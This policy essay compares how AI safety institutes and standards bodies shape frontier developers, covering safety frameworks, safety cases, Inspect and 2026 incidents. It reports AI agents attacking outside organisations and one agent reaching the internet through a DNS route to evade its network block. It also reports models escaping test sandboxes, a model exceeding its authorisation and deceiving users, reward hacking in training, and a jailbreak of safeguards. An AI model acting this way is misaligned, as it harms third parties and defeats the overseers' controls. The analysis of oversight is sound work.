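Before an auditor or a standards committee can check for good practice, someone has to define it. An institute that persuades others to adopt its definition can influence developers for years without any legal powers. UK AISI openly seeks this kind of influence, working with developers and other governments "to affect how AI is developed and to shape global policymaking".

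An institute sets the agenda when it is the first to name a risk or practice and a developer or government then takes it up in a recognisable form, ideally crediting the institute. This test can mislead after a public accident, when several organisations may independently reach the same conclusion within weeks.

### Who came up with safety frameworks?

Governments have promoted safety frameworks more than any other practice but didn't invent them. The non-profit METR says it introduced the idea in 2023. Anthropic published the first framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, that September.

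British officials took up the idea the next month. Five days before the Bletchley summit, they published *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* (2023), a menu of nine practices. The first, "responsible capability scaling", closely resembles Anthropic's policy. Under it, a developer decides in advance how much risk is too much, chooses the protections it will add at each threshold, and prepares to pause if those protections aren't ready.

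Six of the other practices, including outside testing and protection against theft, came from promises that leading companies made to the White House in July 2023. A government was therefore involved, but no safety institute existed yet. Officials added two suggestions, to watch for misuse and to control and audit training data. They presented the paper as a snapshot of what some developers already did and what academics and campaigners were considering.

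Britain's more original contribution was to ask developers to publish their policies before the summit. OpenAI released the first version of its framework that December. Once a policy is public, outsiders can compare it with others and criticise it, and legislators can later require the company to follow it.

Sixteen companies then agreed at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024 to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. METR's first comparison of such frameworks, in August 2024, covered three companies, and its December 2025 edition covered twelve. The additions included Naver of South Korea, G42 of the United Arab Emirates and Cohere of Canada.

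The timing suggests that the Seoul commitments led some companies to publish frameworks sooner than they would have, or to publish them at all. By late 2025 the EU's code of practice and California's new law also called for frameworks, so the commitments weren't the only reason. Even if all twelve policies came from Seoul signatories, eight other signatories had still not published one.

The table compares practices on Britain's 2023 menu with METR's later count.

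| Practice in the 2023 paper | Policies that include it, out of twelve |
|---|---|
| Protections against misuse of a released model | 12 |
| Oversight inside the company and by outsiders | 12 |
| Protection of the model against theft | 11 |
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 |
| Conditions for halting a release | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Controls on training data | Not among the common elements METR identified |

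Only the policies of Naver, Cohere and NVIDIA lack capability thresholds. Thresholds connect a test result to a decision, so a framework without them only loosely resembles the original idea. Britain's suggestion that developers filter dangerous material out of their training data didn't become a normal part of the frameworks, though developers may well do this without mentioning it there.

The UK government also gave more demanding advice, that thresholds should be specific enough for any observers with the same information to agree on whether a model had crossed one. SaferAI's study of published frameworks found hardly any numerical limits on risk, which suggests that few developers set thresholds this specific.

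Governments therefore took up the main idea after a non-profit and a developer had, but they probably did a lot to spread it. Ministers and the summit organisers deserve most of the credit for that, and the institutes' testers played a smaller part.

### Anthropic takes back a promise

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy it would no longer pause if it didn't have a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). METR had counted Anthropic's earlier policy among the eight that included conditions for halting development.

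A reasonable argument for the change is that a company that pauses alone may let a less careful rival take the lead. But almost any developer can point to a rival, so if they all reasoned this way, none would pause. The Seoul commitments were meant to help with this problem by getting many companies to make similar promises at once. However, they were voluntary, and neither UK AISI nor the governments involved could hold Anthropic to its earlier wording.

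Some developers still stop when they think the risk is too high. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company paused internal training and held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company did this after its own agents had attacked Hugging Face, and the attack probably influenced the decision much more than a promise made in Seoul two years earlier.

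### Safety cases

UK AISI has a better claim to have been ahead of developers on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe in a particular setting. A developer might argue, for example, that a model can't help with serious cyberattacks, and support each step with test results. With a safety case, the developer has to show that the model is safe, whereas in an ordinary evaluation the tester has to find a danger.

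AISI announced a research programme on safety cases in August 2024. That November it published a template for arguing that a model lacks dangerous hacking ability. In February 2025 it published papers on how safety cases could help developers put their frameworks into practice, and in May it published an example covering safeguards against misuse. It had also announced an invitation-only conference for companies and researchers to discuss the design of frameworks.

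OpenAI took up safety cases in 2026. In training guidelines published on 29 September, it called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that they would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear power, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. By November, it listed safety cases among the new processes it had introduced.

The order and the form both fit the test. However, OpenAI doesn't appear to have credited UK AISI, and it drew a comparison with aviation and nuclear power, so it could have found the idea there. UK AISI probably had some influence, because it had worked closely with OpenAI for more than a year. But after the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI might have adopted safety cases even without the institute's influence.

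### Software that other testers use

Inspect, UK AISI's free testing software, is the clearest example of other organisations adopting something the institute made. Testers use it to define a task and a way to score the answers, then run the same test on several models. Inspect keeps detailed logs, so other people can check what happened. A companion collection has more than 200 ready-made tests in areas such as coding, reasoning and knowledge.

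Apollo Research, which tests frontier models, tried Inspect for three months and then abandoned its own software. It told AISI that Inspect had "features which would take us months to build ourselves", and now builds all its new tests on Inspect. METR has built its testing platform on top of Inspect and contributes to the code. More than 240 people have contributed.

Cavanaugh and Camilleri report that independent evaluators in the United States and several other national institutes use Inspect. UK AISI has confirmed that other government bodies use it, without naming them. UK AISI doesn't name any frontier developer in its account of who uses Inspect, so adoption is much better documented among outside testers than among the companies whose models they test.

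In June 2026 UK AISI also released an engineering playbook, a guide to everything else a testing team needs. It has five parts:

- Evaluate covers the tests themselves and how to make them repeatable.
- Isolate covers how to contain a model, with stricter measures for riskier work.
- Connect covers access to developers' models, including records of use and control of costs.
- Run covers the computers and data that researchers work with.
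- Scale covers the supercomputers needed to host the largest open-weight models.

A government that wants its own institute could save a lot of time by copying this design. AISI points out that most teams have had to build such systems from scratch, because few earlier teams wrote down how they built theirs.

UK AISI published the playbook about five weeks before agents in one of its own tests attacked real people and organisations online. Evidently, either the playbook's advice on isolation was incomplete or AISI's staff didn't follow it closely enough. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) explains how the institute changed its security afterwards, partly to help others who do similar work.

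If most evaluators use Inspect, a fault in it could distort many organisations' results at once, and the agreement between those results would look more convincing than it should. Publishing the code reduces this risk because hundreds of people can look for faults.

Inspect affects how people test more than which risks they test for, since an evaluator could also use it to measure how well a model writes poetry. The ready-made tests influence the agenda more, because a small team with little time will often run what is already available.

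### From a laboratory report to a prime minister's speech

UK AISI published its first Frontier AI Trends Report in December 2025, based on two years of its own tests. According to DSIT, models' success rate on apprentice-level cyber tasks rose from under 9% in 2023 to about 50% in 2025. In 2025 a model also completed an expert-level task for the first time. Such tasks can require ten years of experience. The length of some cyber tasks that models could complete alone was doubling roughly every eight months.

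AISI soon updated that last figure, reporting in May 2026 that the doubling had sped up and that recent models had exceeded its earlier trends. An annual report on frontier AI can go out of date before the next one appears, so the institute has good reason to publish shorter updates as well.

The Trends Report makes no policy recommendations. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* describes it as a shared evidence base that should counter hype and misinformation. The lack of recommendations makes the findings easier for people with different politics to accept, but it also lets a minister praise the report without acting on it.

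The best example of UK AISI influencing a government is its May 2026 report on whether AI systems would become harder to oversee and what might cause that. Six months later, Andy Burnham raised the same concern in a warning to MPs and credited the institute, but he announced no new duties on developers.

MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee have gone further than ministers. Their report *Guardrails for growth* (2026) called UK AISI's work "invaluable" and identified ten gaps in British policy, including the lack of a legal right to examine models, of mandatory incident reporting, and of a power to stop a release. The committee argued that the government, which is answerable to Parliament, should decide which risks are acceptable. It also noted that voluntary cooperation doesn't guarantee that anyone acts when the institute and a company disagree about a model's safety.

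Ministers had offered much less in October. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of technology, found "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers" in their plans, according to ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*. So UK AISI has clearly helped put frontier AI on the British government's agenda, but the government hasn't yet acted on most of it.

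### The International AI Safety Report

UK AISI also coordinates the International AI Safety Report, a review of the scientific evidence on advanced AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and independent experts write it. The interim edition came out on 17 May 2024, just before the Seoul summit, and described what experts knew and where they disagreed. The first full edition followed in January 2025.

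Governments take part in the International AI Safety Report by sending representatives to an advisory panel. Australia's representative was Liming Zhu, a research director at its national science agency, and several Australian non-profits and companies also contributed. The report's *Second key update* (2025) covered technical safeguards and risk management. Like the Trends Report, it made no specific policy recommendations.

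The review probably matters most to governments with few AI specialists, because it gives them a summary that doesn't come from a developer. UK AISI can claim credit for getting it written, but much less for its conclusions, which belong to Bengio and the other experts. Only a law or policy that cites the review as a reason would show how far governments rely on it, since a general statement of support is weak evidence.

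### Paying for research

UK AISI's grants affect the agenda more slowly. In February 2026 the Alignment Project, a coalition the institute runs to fund research on making AI systems act as people intend, announced its first 60 projects. New partners had brought total funding to £27 million, enough for an average of £450,000 per project.

An earlier, smaller scheme offered grants of up to £200,000 for research on how society can withstand harm from AI. It made 20 awards in April 2025, worth at most £4 million in total.

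AISI also publishes lists of problems that it wants researchers to work on. One is how to prevent misuse of a model that a company hosts on its own computers, whether through training, monitoring or restrictions on who can use the model. AISI can fund work on these problems, which gives university researchers who might have studied something else a reason to work on them instead.

There seems to be no public example yet of a developer adopting a method from these grants, which isn't surprising for projects announced in 2026. The grants also take up the time of staff who could be testing models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri don't want the institute to overstretch its technical staff, for example by becoming a research funder.

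The argument for the grants is that developers already pay for a lot of safety research and choose questions that suit them. Public money can support work that no developer would pay for, such as research that might show its own safeguards don't work. How well the Alignment Project does this will depend partly on how much say its partners have over what it funds.

### What has the international network agreed?

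The institutes cooperate in pairs and through a network. The British and American institutes signed an agreement in April 2024 to test models together and share research, staff and access to models. The agreement led to several joint tests, including those of o1 and Kimi K3. Britain has made similar agreements with other countries, most recently with Australia in May 2026 and Germany in June 2026.

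The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. It dropped the word "safety", as the British and American institutes did when they changed their names. The new name also describes a narrower purpose of agreeing on how to measure AI systems. Governments can cooperate on that even if they disagree about how much risk to accept.

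Methods for measuring AI capabilities need improvement. When the British and American institutes tested o1 on similar hacking puzzles, they disagreed about whether it was the best model. If ten institutes each use their own methods, a developer can quote whichever result it likes best.

In July 2025 the institutes published the results of a joint exercise on testing AI agents, which covered leaks of sensitive information, fraud and cyber threats. The main aim was to improve test methods, so the results are useful to other testers but gave developers less to act on than a report about faults in a particular product would have.

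The network has since met several times, including in Seoul in July 2026, to work out international best practice. According to AISI, its members publish lists of open questions alongside the points they agree on. No developer appears to have publicly adopted a test because the network had agreed on it. Inspect has probably done more so far to make testing uniform, because evaluators use it to save work and didn't have to wait for a committee to approve it.

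### The rush to write rules in autumn 2026

AI agents from several companies attacked outside organisations during tests in 2026. Developers and governments then published advice on preventing such attacks, all within weeks of one another, so it is hard to say who led.

OpenAI's guidelines of 29 September came first and cover reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI recommended checking training data by hand, penalising attempts to cheat, and storing records of agents' actions where nobody can alter them. It also recommended live monitoring that can pause a run and alert staff, The Indian Express reports.

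CAISI published its advice on 16 October with the NSA and CISA. The ten voluntary practices cover how to prepare for an incident, detect it, respond, recover and report it. Under them, a developer should give agents only the access they need, use each set of computers once, and allow only a short list of network connections. It should expect agents to find any mistakes in the set-up. Its leaders should be satisfied with the precautions before a run starts, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

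Although the government acted 17 days after the developer, NIST had started work earlier. The White House called for work on AI incidents in its July 2025 AI Action Plan, and NIST held a workshop on the subject in May 2026, before the Hugging Face attack. ExecutiveGov's *NIST, NSA, CISA Issue AI Incident Response Practices* notes that members of a task group in NIST's AI consortium then commented on the advice. Since companies belong to the consortium, ideas may have passed in both directions.

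The most original part of the American document may be its definition of a control incident, in which an AI system takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and that break its operator's rules or security measures. Unlike an ordinary cybersecurity incident, where somebody attacks a computer system, a control incident starts with the AI system itself. An incident doesn't qualify just because an agent obeys instructions that an attacker planted. The document also has a category for near misses.

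UK AISI's July 2026 accident would probably meet the definition, since nobody had told the agents to attack real software projects. The errors in the task instructions wouldn't exclude it, because the definition covers agents that exploit a weakness caused by human error.

Agreed definitions could have a lasting effect. Britain is considering rules on reporting AI incidents and near misses, and critics have already asked how those terms will be defined. If British or US state lawmakers adopted the American definitions, CAISI would have a much stronger claim to have set the agenda.

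### UK AISI's paper on best practice

UK AISI published its own proposals, *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), on 12 October, between the releases of OpenAI's guidelines and the American practices. The proposals are the institute's first step towards keeping a promise Burnham made to the United Nations on 22 September, that Britain would work towards principles and standards for developing the most capable systems securely and with appropriate transparency.

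In the paper, the institute sets out the technical practices and controls that it thinks developers most urgently need. It argues that AI progress has outpaced several existing ways of managing risk, and that dangers now appear earlier, while a company is still developing a model. For example, an agent that escapes its controls during training can do harm before anyone has asked UK AISI to test it. This is a significant change of emphasis for an institute that became known for testing models shortly before release.

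AISI states that it is "not seeking to mandate requirements for frontier developers" and wants to contribute its expertise to an industry-wide effort. British officials took the same position in 2023, when they stressed that they weren't mandating any of the nine practices in *Emerging processes*. The approach has remained voluntary for three years, through a change of government and a series of attacks by AI agents.

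Giving voluntary advice helps UK AISI keep developers' cooperation. The institute can also change the advice quickly if it turns out to be wrong, which matters when the methods are new. But the least careful developers are the most likely to ignore it.

UK AISI plans to work with developers and others to establish best practice that could later inform formal technical standards. Formal standards could take a long time, since ISO and IEC allow three years for each one. It would be quicker to publish agreed practices first and let a standards committee adopt the ones that last. The prime minister's G20 deadline for details of new international standards suggests that the government wants to move faster than standards committees usually do.

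Buyers could give UK AISI's advice some force even without a general law on frontier AI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri suggest that the institute help set requirements for firms that test AI for critical services such as energy. Britain's national accreditation body could then certify the firms that meet them. Developers that wanted to sell to those services might have to pass tests designed with the institute's help. Ministers would have to widen the institute's remit for this.

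No frontier developer seems to have publicly adopted the October proposals or explained why it won't. The nearest thing to a response was a BBC interview with Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, published the same day. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that he considered Britain well placed to help lead work on AI safety guidelines. That supports Britain's role but doesn't commit Microsoft to any particular practice.

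In November OpenAI said it now trains its most advanced models without live internet access and monitors all internal use of models with tools. UK AISI had tightened its own controls on internet access and monitoring a few weeks earlier, but OpenAI attributes its changes to the Hugging Face attack.

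## What else drives developers' decisions, and how do the two kinds of body compare?

Accidents like the Hugging Face attack led to most of the pauses in 2026, and developers' own tests led to most of the other delays. The main exception is the suspension of Claude Fable 5 in June, which the US government brought about with a letter.

### OpenAI's pauses and restrictions

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons for slowing down that summer: the Hugging Face attack and early evidence that GPT-6 Astra might be Critical for cybersecurity. The company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August.

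According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), the evidence about Astra came from internal tests and expert assessments. In later tests, Astra broke out of a hardened web browser and ran commands on the computer underneath. OpenAI reported that Astra also found two unknown flaws while working on a set of known ones.

OpenAI applied its own safety framework, which requires stronger safeguards for a Critical model both during development and before release. An unnamed White House official said the company had "voluntarily informed the administration" of the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). California law requires OpenAI to follow its framework, which may have strengthened the case for caution, but OpenAI didn't mention the law when it announced its decision.

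The September pause began after an OpenAI agent that was supposed to be offline reached the internet. On 20 September, during training, OpenAI asked the agent to find information about the author of a blog post. When its search tool failed, the agent found that the system for looking up web addresses could still reach the internet, and used it to send questions to an outside chatbot. Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) reports that staff stopped the run about two and a half hours after a reviewer acknowledged an alert. OpenAI then paused all other training of its most capable models, along with tests and other uses that involved tools.

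OpenAI said its safety case had assumed the model couldn't reach the internet. UK AISI had been promoting safety cases since 2024, so it may have influenced how OpenAI judged the failure. But OpenAI found the problem and made the decision itself.

Bad publicity may have added to the pressure. OpenAI announced the pause hours after disclosing that its agents had behaved unexpectedly on federal websites, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026). Transluce, a private evaluator, also reported that agents apparently from OpenAI had tried and failed to hack a Department of Education site. OpenAI had not confirmed this.

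On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model fell short on staying within its authorisation and on telling users what it had done. The claim that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor comes from a Wall Street Journal report (Rai, 2026, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*).

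UK AISI had already found that the previous model, GPT-6 Astra, went beyond its instructions in simulated attacks. That finding may have made OpenAI more alert to the problem, but the company attributed its decision on GPT-6.1 to its own tests.

### Anthropic's pauses

OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped a test environment prompted Anthropic to look for accidents of its own. Two days later, on 23 July, Anthropic stopped all cyber tests and began to review 141,006 past runs. In six of them, Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). The runs had used a test environment from Irregular, a private evaluator. Because of a misunderstanding between the two companies, the environment had internet access that neither knew about.

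UK AISI reported its own accident with Mythos 5 on 4 August. Nolan (2026) reports that Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks after the two sets of incidents. The institute therefore contributed to one of the year's few training pauses through an accident in its own laboratory rather than a planned test result.

The accidents also led Anthropic to ask every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to certain practices. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) lists them: testers should normally cut off internet access, check that each task is solvable, tell the model what is out of bounds and monitor it live. These precautions are sensible, and UK AISI adopted similar ones, but they show that a developer can set conditions for the people who are meant to check its work.

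Anthropic had slowed down earlier in the year without a public accident to prompt it. In February it undid three days of training on Mythos Preview after seeing signs that the model was learning to earn rewards without doing its tasks properly. In April it froze changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in more than 10% of the environments.

### Why Anthropic switched off Claude Fable 5

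Bloomberg reported in September, via Business Standard, that the US government had earlier blocked Anthropic from releasing its latest models to any foreign national. This almost certainly refers to the order of 12 June, which explains the Fable 5 suspension. The order was separate from the British dispute over Mythos 5.1 in September.

Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. It gave Mythos 5, the same model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon researchers then got Fable to identify software flaws despite its safeguards and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. After the government learned of their report, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that foreign nationals, including the company's own staff, could use the two models only under a government licence.

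The order didn't cover Americans. But Anthropic had less than ninety minutes to comply, according to Gizmodo, and couldn't reliably check its users' nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026).

CAISI's part in the decision is unclear. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export-control bureau, told Congress that the order was based on "our evaluation of the risks". When members asked whether his bureau had done its own analysis, he pointed to CAISI as the part of the Commerce Department that assesses models (S&P Global (2026)). His answer suggests a larger role for CAISI than Transformer's account, which says CAISI's evaluations mattered little. But Kessler doesn't seem to have said that CAISI examined the Amazon technique before Lutnick sent the letter. He also declined to confirm or deny a Wall Street Journal report that Amazon's chief executive,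 Andy Jassy, had raised concerns with the White House.

Anthropic considered the technique minor. It said many weaker models could find the same flaws, and every model it tested could write the same demonstration. Even so, it trained a new filter that blocks the technique more than 99% of the time but also rejects more harmless requests. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards before the government lifted the controls on 30 June, 18 days after imposing them.

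This is probably the closest an institute has come to affecting a release, and its test may have helped a model return to the market. The government hasn't said publicly how much the test result mattered.

### The power behind the order

The Commerce Department used an "is informed" letter, which privately tells a company that it needs a licence to export something. According to Lawfare, the requirement takes effect immediately, without the public consultation that a new rule would need. Just Security reports that the department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict exports of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But the Fable order was the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

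American export rules can also apply inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology to a foreign national there, the rules treat the release as an export to that person's home country, known as a deemed export.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* casts doubt on whether using a chatbot counts as a release of technology. The user receives answers but not the model's weights, the numbers that make it work. The department has treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules and said that potential access to a technology isn't a release.

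The department could reply that foreign companies copy a model's abilities by training their own models on its answers, which is known as distillation. The essay counters that a skilled programmer can similarly work out ordinary software's source code from the version that runs on a computer, yet the rules don't count sharing that version as a deemed export. The essay also calls it odd that the department barred foreigners of every nationality when the rule it cited is about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China.

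A company called Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. The government lifted the controls a week later, so judges may never rule on the challenge. The order had already worked, because Anthropic complied the day it was issued despite disagreeing with it.

### What the government gained

The government also influenced OpenAI's next release. It asked the company to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners at first, according to Sobhan (2026) in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. *Fable’s Return and Fallout* goes further, saying the government required a preview before the wider release in July.

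Kessler then linked export controls to the supposedly voluntary 30-day review in Trump's June order. He told Congress that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's procedure. Developers therefore have good reason not to treat the review as optional.

Anthropic promised the government earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards, along with staff time and computing power for testing. CAISI may benefit from these promises, although it has no legal right to test anything. Anthropic also supports giving the government the power to block unsafe releases, as long as Congress defines that power in law and officials follow a fair and transparent process.

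### The main decisions side by side

| Decision in 2026 | Who or what revealed the problem | Who decided | Part played by outsiders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Amazon researchers | Commerce Department for foreign nationals; Anthropic for everyone else | Export-control law; CAISI tested the safeguards before access returned |
| OpenAI's summer training pause | The Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's tests of Astra | OpenAI | No institute or standard credited |
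| GPT-6 Astra's restricted release | OpenAI's tests and expert assessments | OpenAI | No institute or standard credited with the restriction |
| Anthropic's pauses after July | Anthropic's review and UK AISI's accident | Anthropic | OpenAI's disclosure prompted the review |
| OpenAI's September pause | OpenAI's monitoring | OpenAI | None credited |
| Shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI's internal tests | OpenAI | None credited |

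Neither company named a standard as the reason for any of these decisions. That is unsurprising, because ISO/IEC 42001 and NIST's framework don't set a level of danger at which a developer has to stop.

### Competition, investors and customers

In mid-August Anthropic insisted that its safety measures were strong enough that it didn't need to slow down. OpenAI announced its pause a few days later. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that both companies were preparing for expected stock-market listings. Investors could press for or against a pause, since a delay reduces sales but a serious accident could ruin a listing. There is no public evidence that investors caused or prevented any of these pauses.

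Competition makes safety measures harder to sustain. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring needs about 20% as much computing as the work it monitors. A rival that skipped the monitoring could use that computing to build a better model. This helps explain why Anthropic wants a coordinated way to slow the whole industry, with checks that companies are complying.

Customers have a clearer effect on safeguards than on release dates. Many complained that Fable blocked harmless requests, and Anthropic promised to reduce these errors. Customers' demand for fewer refusals conflicts with what the government and the institutes want, which is safeguards that are harder to break. However, Anthropic also required customers to let it keep their data for 30 days to investigate misuse, even though it expected this to hurt business.

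### Private evaluators

Private evaluators such as the non-profit METR do much of the same work as the institutes, and sometimes get equally good access. Anthropic discussed giving METR every transcript from its July incidents and letting it run the models involved. OpenAI has already published METR's independent review of the Hugging Face attack, according to ITPro's *Anthropic resumes model testing after recent cyber incidents*. UK AISI, a government laboratory, also planned to have METR review its own accident.

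The institutes have some advantages. CAISI can test models in classified settings, and both institutes can draw on the knowledge of their national security agencies. UK AISI has also spent months studying the safeguards of competing companies. But American evaluators don't face the diplomatic problem that made UK AISI lose access in September, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri see them as growing competition for UK AISI.

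Neither type of evaluator is fully independent. Governments fund the institutes and can restrict what they publish, as CAISI's silence suggests. Private evaluators need developers' cooperation and may need their business. Anthropic described Irregular as an evaluation partner and wrote about doing more checks on the "vendors" it relies on. In its July and August posts on the incidents, it didn't say whether it would pay METR for the planned review. A review is more convincing if the company being reviewed doesn't pay for it and can't veto publication.

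How much evaluators publish varies more between individual organizations than between the public and private sectors. UK AISI publishes detailed results and METR's review of OpenAI is public, but CAISI has stopped publishing its reports on particular AI systems. Apollo Research and METR use UK AISI's Inspect software, so the two sectors share some methods.

Transluce's finding about the Department of Education suggests that evaluators may also be able to investigate agents without the developer's permission, by spotting the traces the agents leave on the internet. They would see only a small part of what happened, but the developer couldn't stop the investigation by withdrawing access.

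### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026 Anthropic promised to have outside evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI promised to do the same. These evaluators could fill an important gap, because tests shortly before a release come too late to prevent an accident during training.

Both companies have found that such tests also miss important problems. Anthropic admitted that its pre-release checks had not revealed misalignment as severe as that behind its incidents. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes how the company had earlier suspended internal access to a long-running model after seeing new kinds of failure that its tests had missed. An outsider who could watch training and internal use might have noticed these problems sooner, and could also have asked why OpenAI took so long to stop the September run.

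Embedded evaluators might also become too friendly with the people they work with every day. They will find it hard to write an unwelcome report if the company can send them home for it. They will have more influence if they can publish without the company's approval and take urgent concerns to its board or the government. Even then, they will have no control over a release if the company can ignore their advice.

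### Institutes and standards bodies compared

The table compares the two kinds of body on the four kinds of influence, how quickly they work, and how long the results last.

| | AI safety institutes | Standards bodies |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda | Promote specific risks, tests and practices, such as safety cases | Promote general management practices, which some safety frameworks cite |
| Knowledge of a model | Strong: they find and measure specific abilities and flaws | Weak: certificates don't show how a model behaves |
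| Changes to models or safeguards | Several fixes that OpenAI and Anthropic have confirmed | No publicly known change to a frontier model |
| Release | No known delay; CAISI tested Fable's safeguards before its return | No known effect |
| Speed | Days to months | Often about three years |
| Durability | Findings date quickly, and access can end suddenly | Standards can remain useful for years, and gain force if laws refer to them |

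The case for the institutes rests on what they have already done. CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent that OpenAI fixed within a business day. An ISO committee couldn't have found them, because it would never have examined the product. The institutes can also turn to a new danger within weeks, as UK AISI did when it simulated supply-chain attacks soon after its July accident.

The institutes' influence depends on governments and companies that can change their minds. A White House request temporarily interrupted UK AISI's access, and CAISI's leaders ended its public reports without a vote. Companies can also ignore the institutes' findings. Even a good fix protects only one company's products, unless other companies have the same flaw and hear about it.

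Supporters of standards can accept all this and still argue that the comparison comes too early. Standards work slowly, and they gain influence when laws and contracts refer to them. They can then reach companies that would never volunteer for a test, and they survive changes of minister. Delays in the EU's standards have already helped to postpone its rules for high-risk AI by more than a year, a bigger effect on the law than any institute's report has had. If the EU cited a harmonised standard for testing frontier models, that standard could influence every developer that sells there.

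The Fable dispute shows why such a standard would be useful. Anthropic and the government disagreed about how serious the Amazon technique was, and Anthropic pointed out that the industry had no agreed way to measure this. Within three weeks of the order, it was drafting one with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. They proposed to score a jailbreak on four things:

- how much it lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow
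- how many kinds of harmful task it works for
- how little effort it takes to turn into an attack
- how easily other people could find it

By Anthropic's account, the Amazon technique would score low on the first two. It might score high on the third, because it essentially involved asking Fable to read some code and fix the flaws. The final rating would therefore depend on how much weight each score gets, which Anthropic's outline doesn't specify. Developers benefit from weights that make most jailbreaks look minor, so they shouldn't choose the weights alone.

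The two kinds of body could help each other here. UK AISI and CAISI know from their own attacks which jailbreaks are dangerous, so they could test whether the scores match what they have found. A standards body could then give other companies and governments a say before the method became permanent. But developers are writing the first version themselves, because nobody would want to wait three years for it.

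An institute with early access can influence a model due out next month far more than a standards committee can. Standards bodies could have more influence on models in the 2030s, but only if they write requirements specific enough to test and lawmakers make developers meet them.

### Does testing make developers look safer than they are?

Critics often object that voluntary testing lets developers benefit from a government's reputation while keeping full control. A company can announce that a national laboratory has tested its model, and customers may assume that the laboratory approved it.

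Anthropic's defence of Fable gives this objection some support. On the day of the order, Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) cited tests by the US government, UK AISI, private organisations and its own staff. These testers had together spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards, but Anthropic didn't say how many hours each had contributed. Later that month, the company said CAISI's researchers agreed that its safeguards were "extraordinarily strong". The public learned of CAISI's opinion from Anthropic, the company CAISI had tested, and didn't get the figures needed to judge that opinion.

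The credibility that developers gain from outside testing has limits. The US government blocked Fable even though its own testers had helped examine the safeguards, so the tests didn't protect Anthropic from the officials who mattered most.

The institutes reply that they don't certify models, and their o1 report carried a disclaimer saying so. UK AISI also publishes results that developers would rather not advertise, such as GPT-6 Astra's simulated attacks. The testing has led to fixes, which suggests that it isn't only for show.

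This reply is convincing about the institutes' intentions, but it doesn't address how companies use the institutes' names. Few customers will read a disclaimer in a technical report. An institute could reduce the problem by publishing a short summary on launch day, listing what it tested, how long it had and which serious flaws remained. It could also make this a condition of testing, so that a developer couldn't quote the praise and leave out the rest. Developers might refuse, but the public would learn something from a refusal too.

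More broadly, critics worry that voluntary tests make laws seem unnecessary. The evidence from Britain is mixed. Ministers have repeatedly praised UK AISI while declining to give it powers, as the critics would expect. But the MPs on the business committee used the limits of voluntary testing to argue for stronger legal powers.
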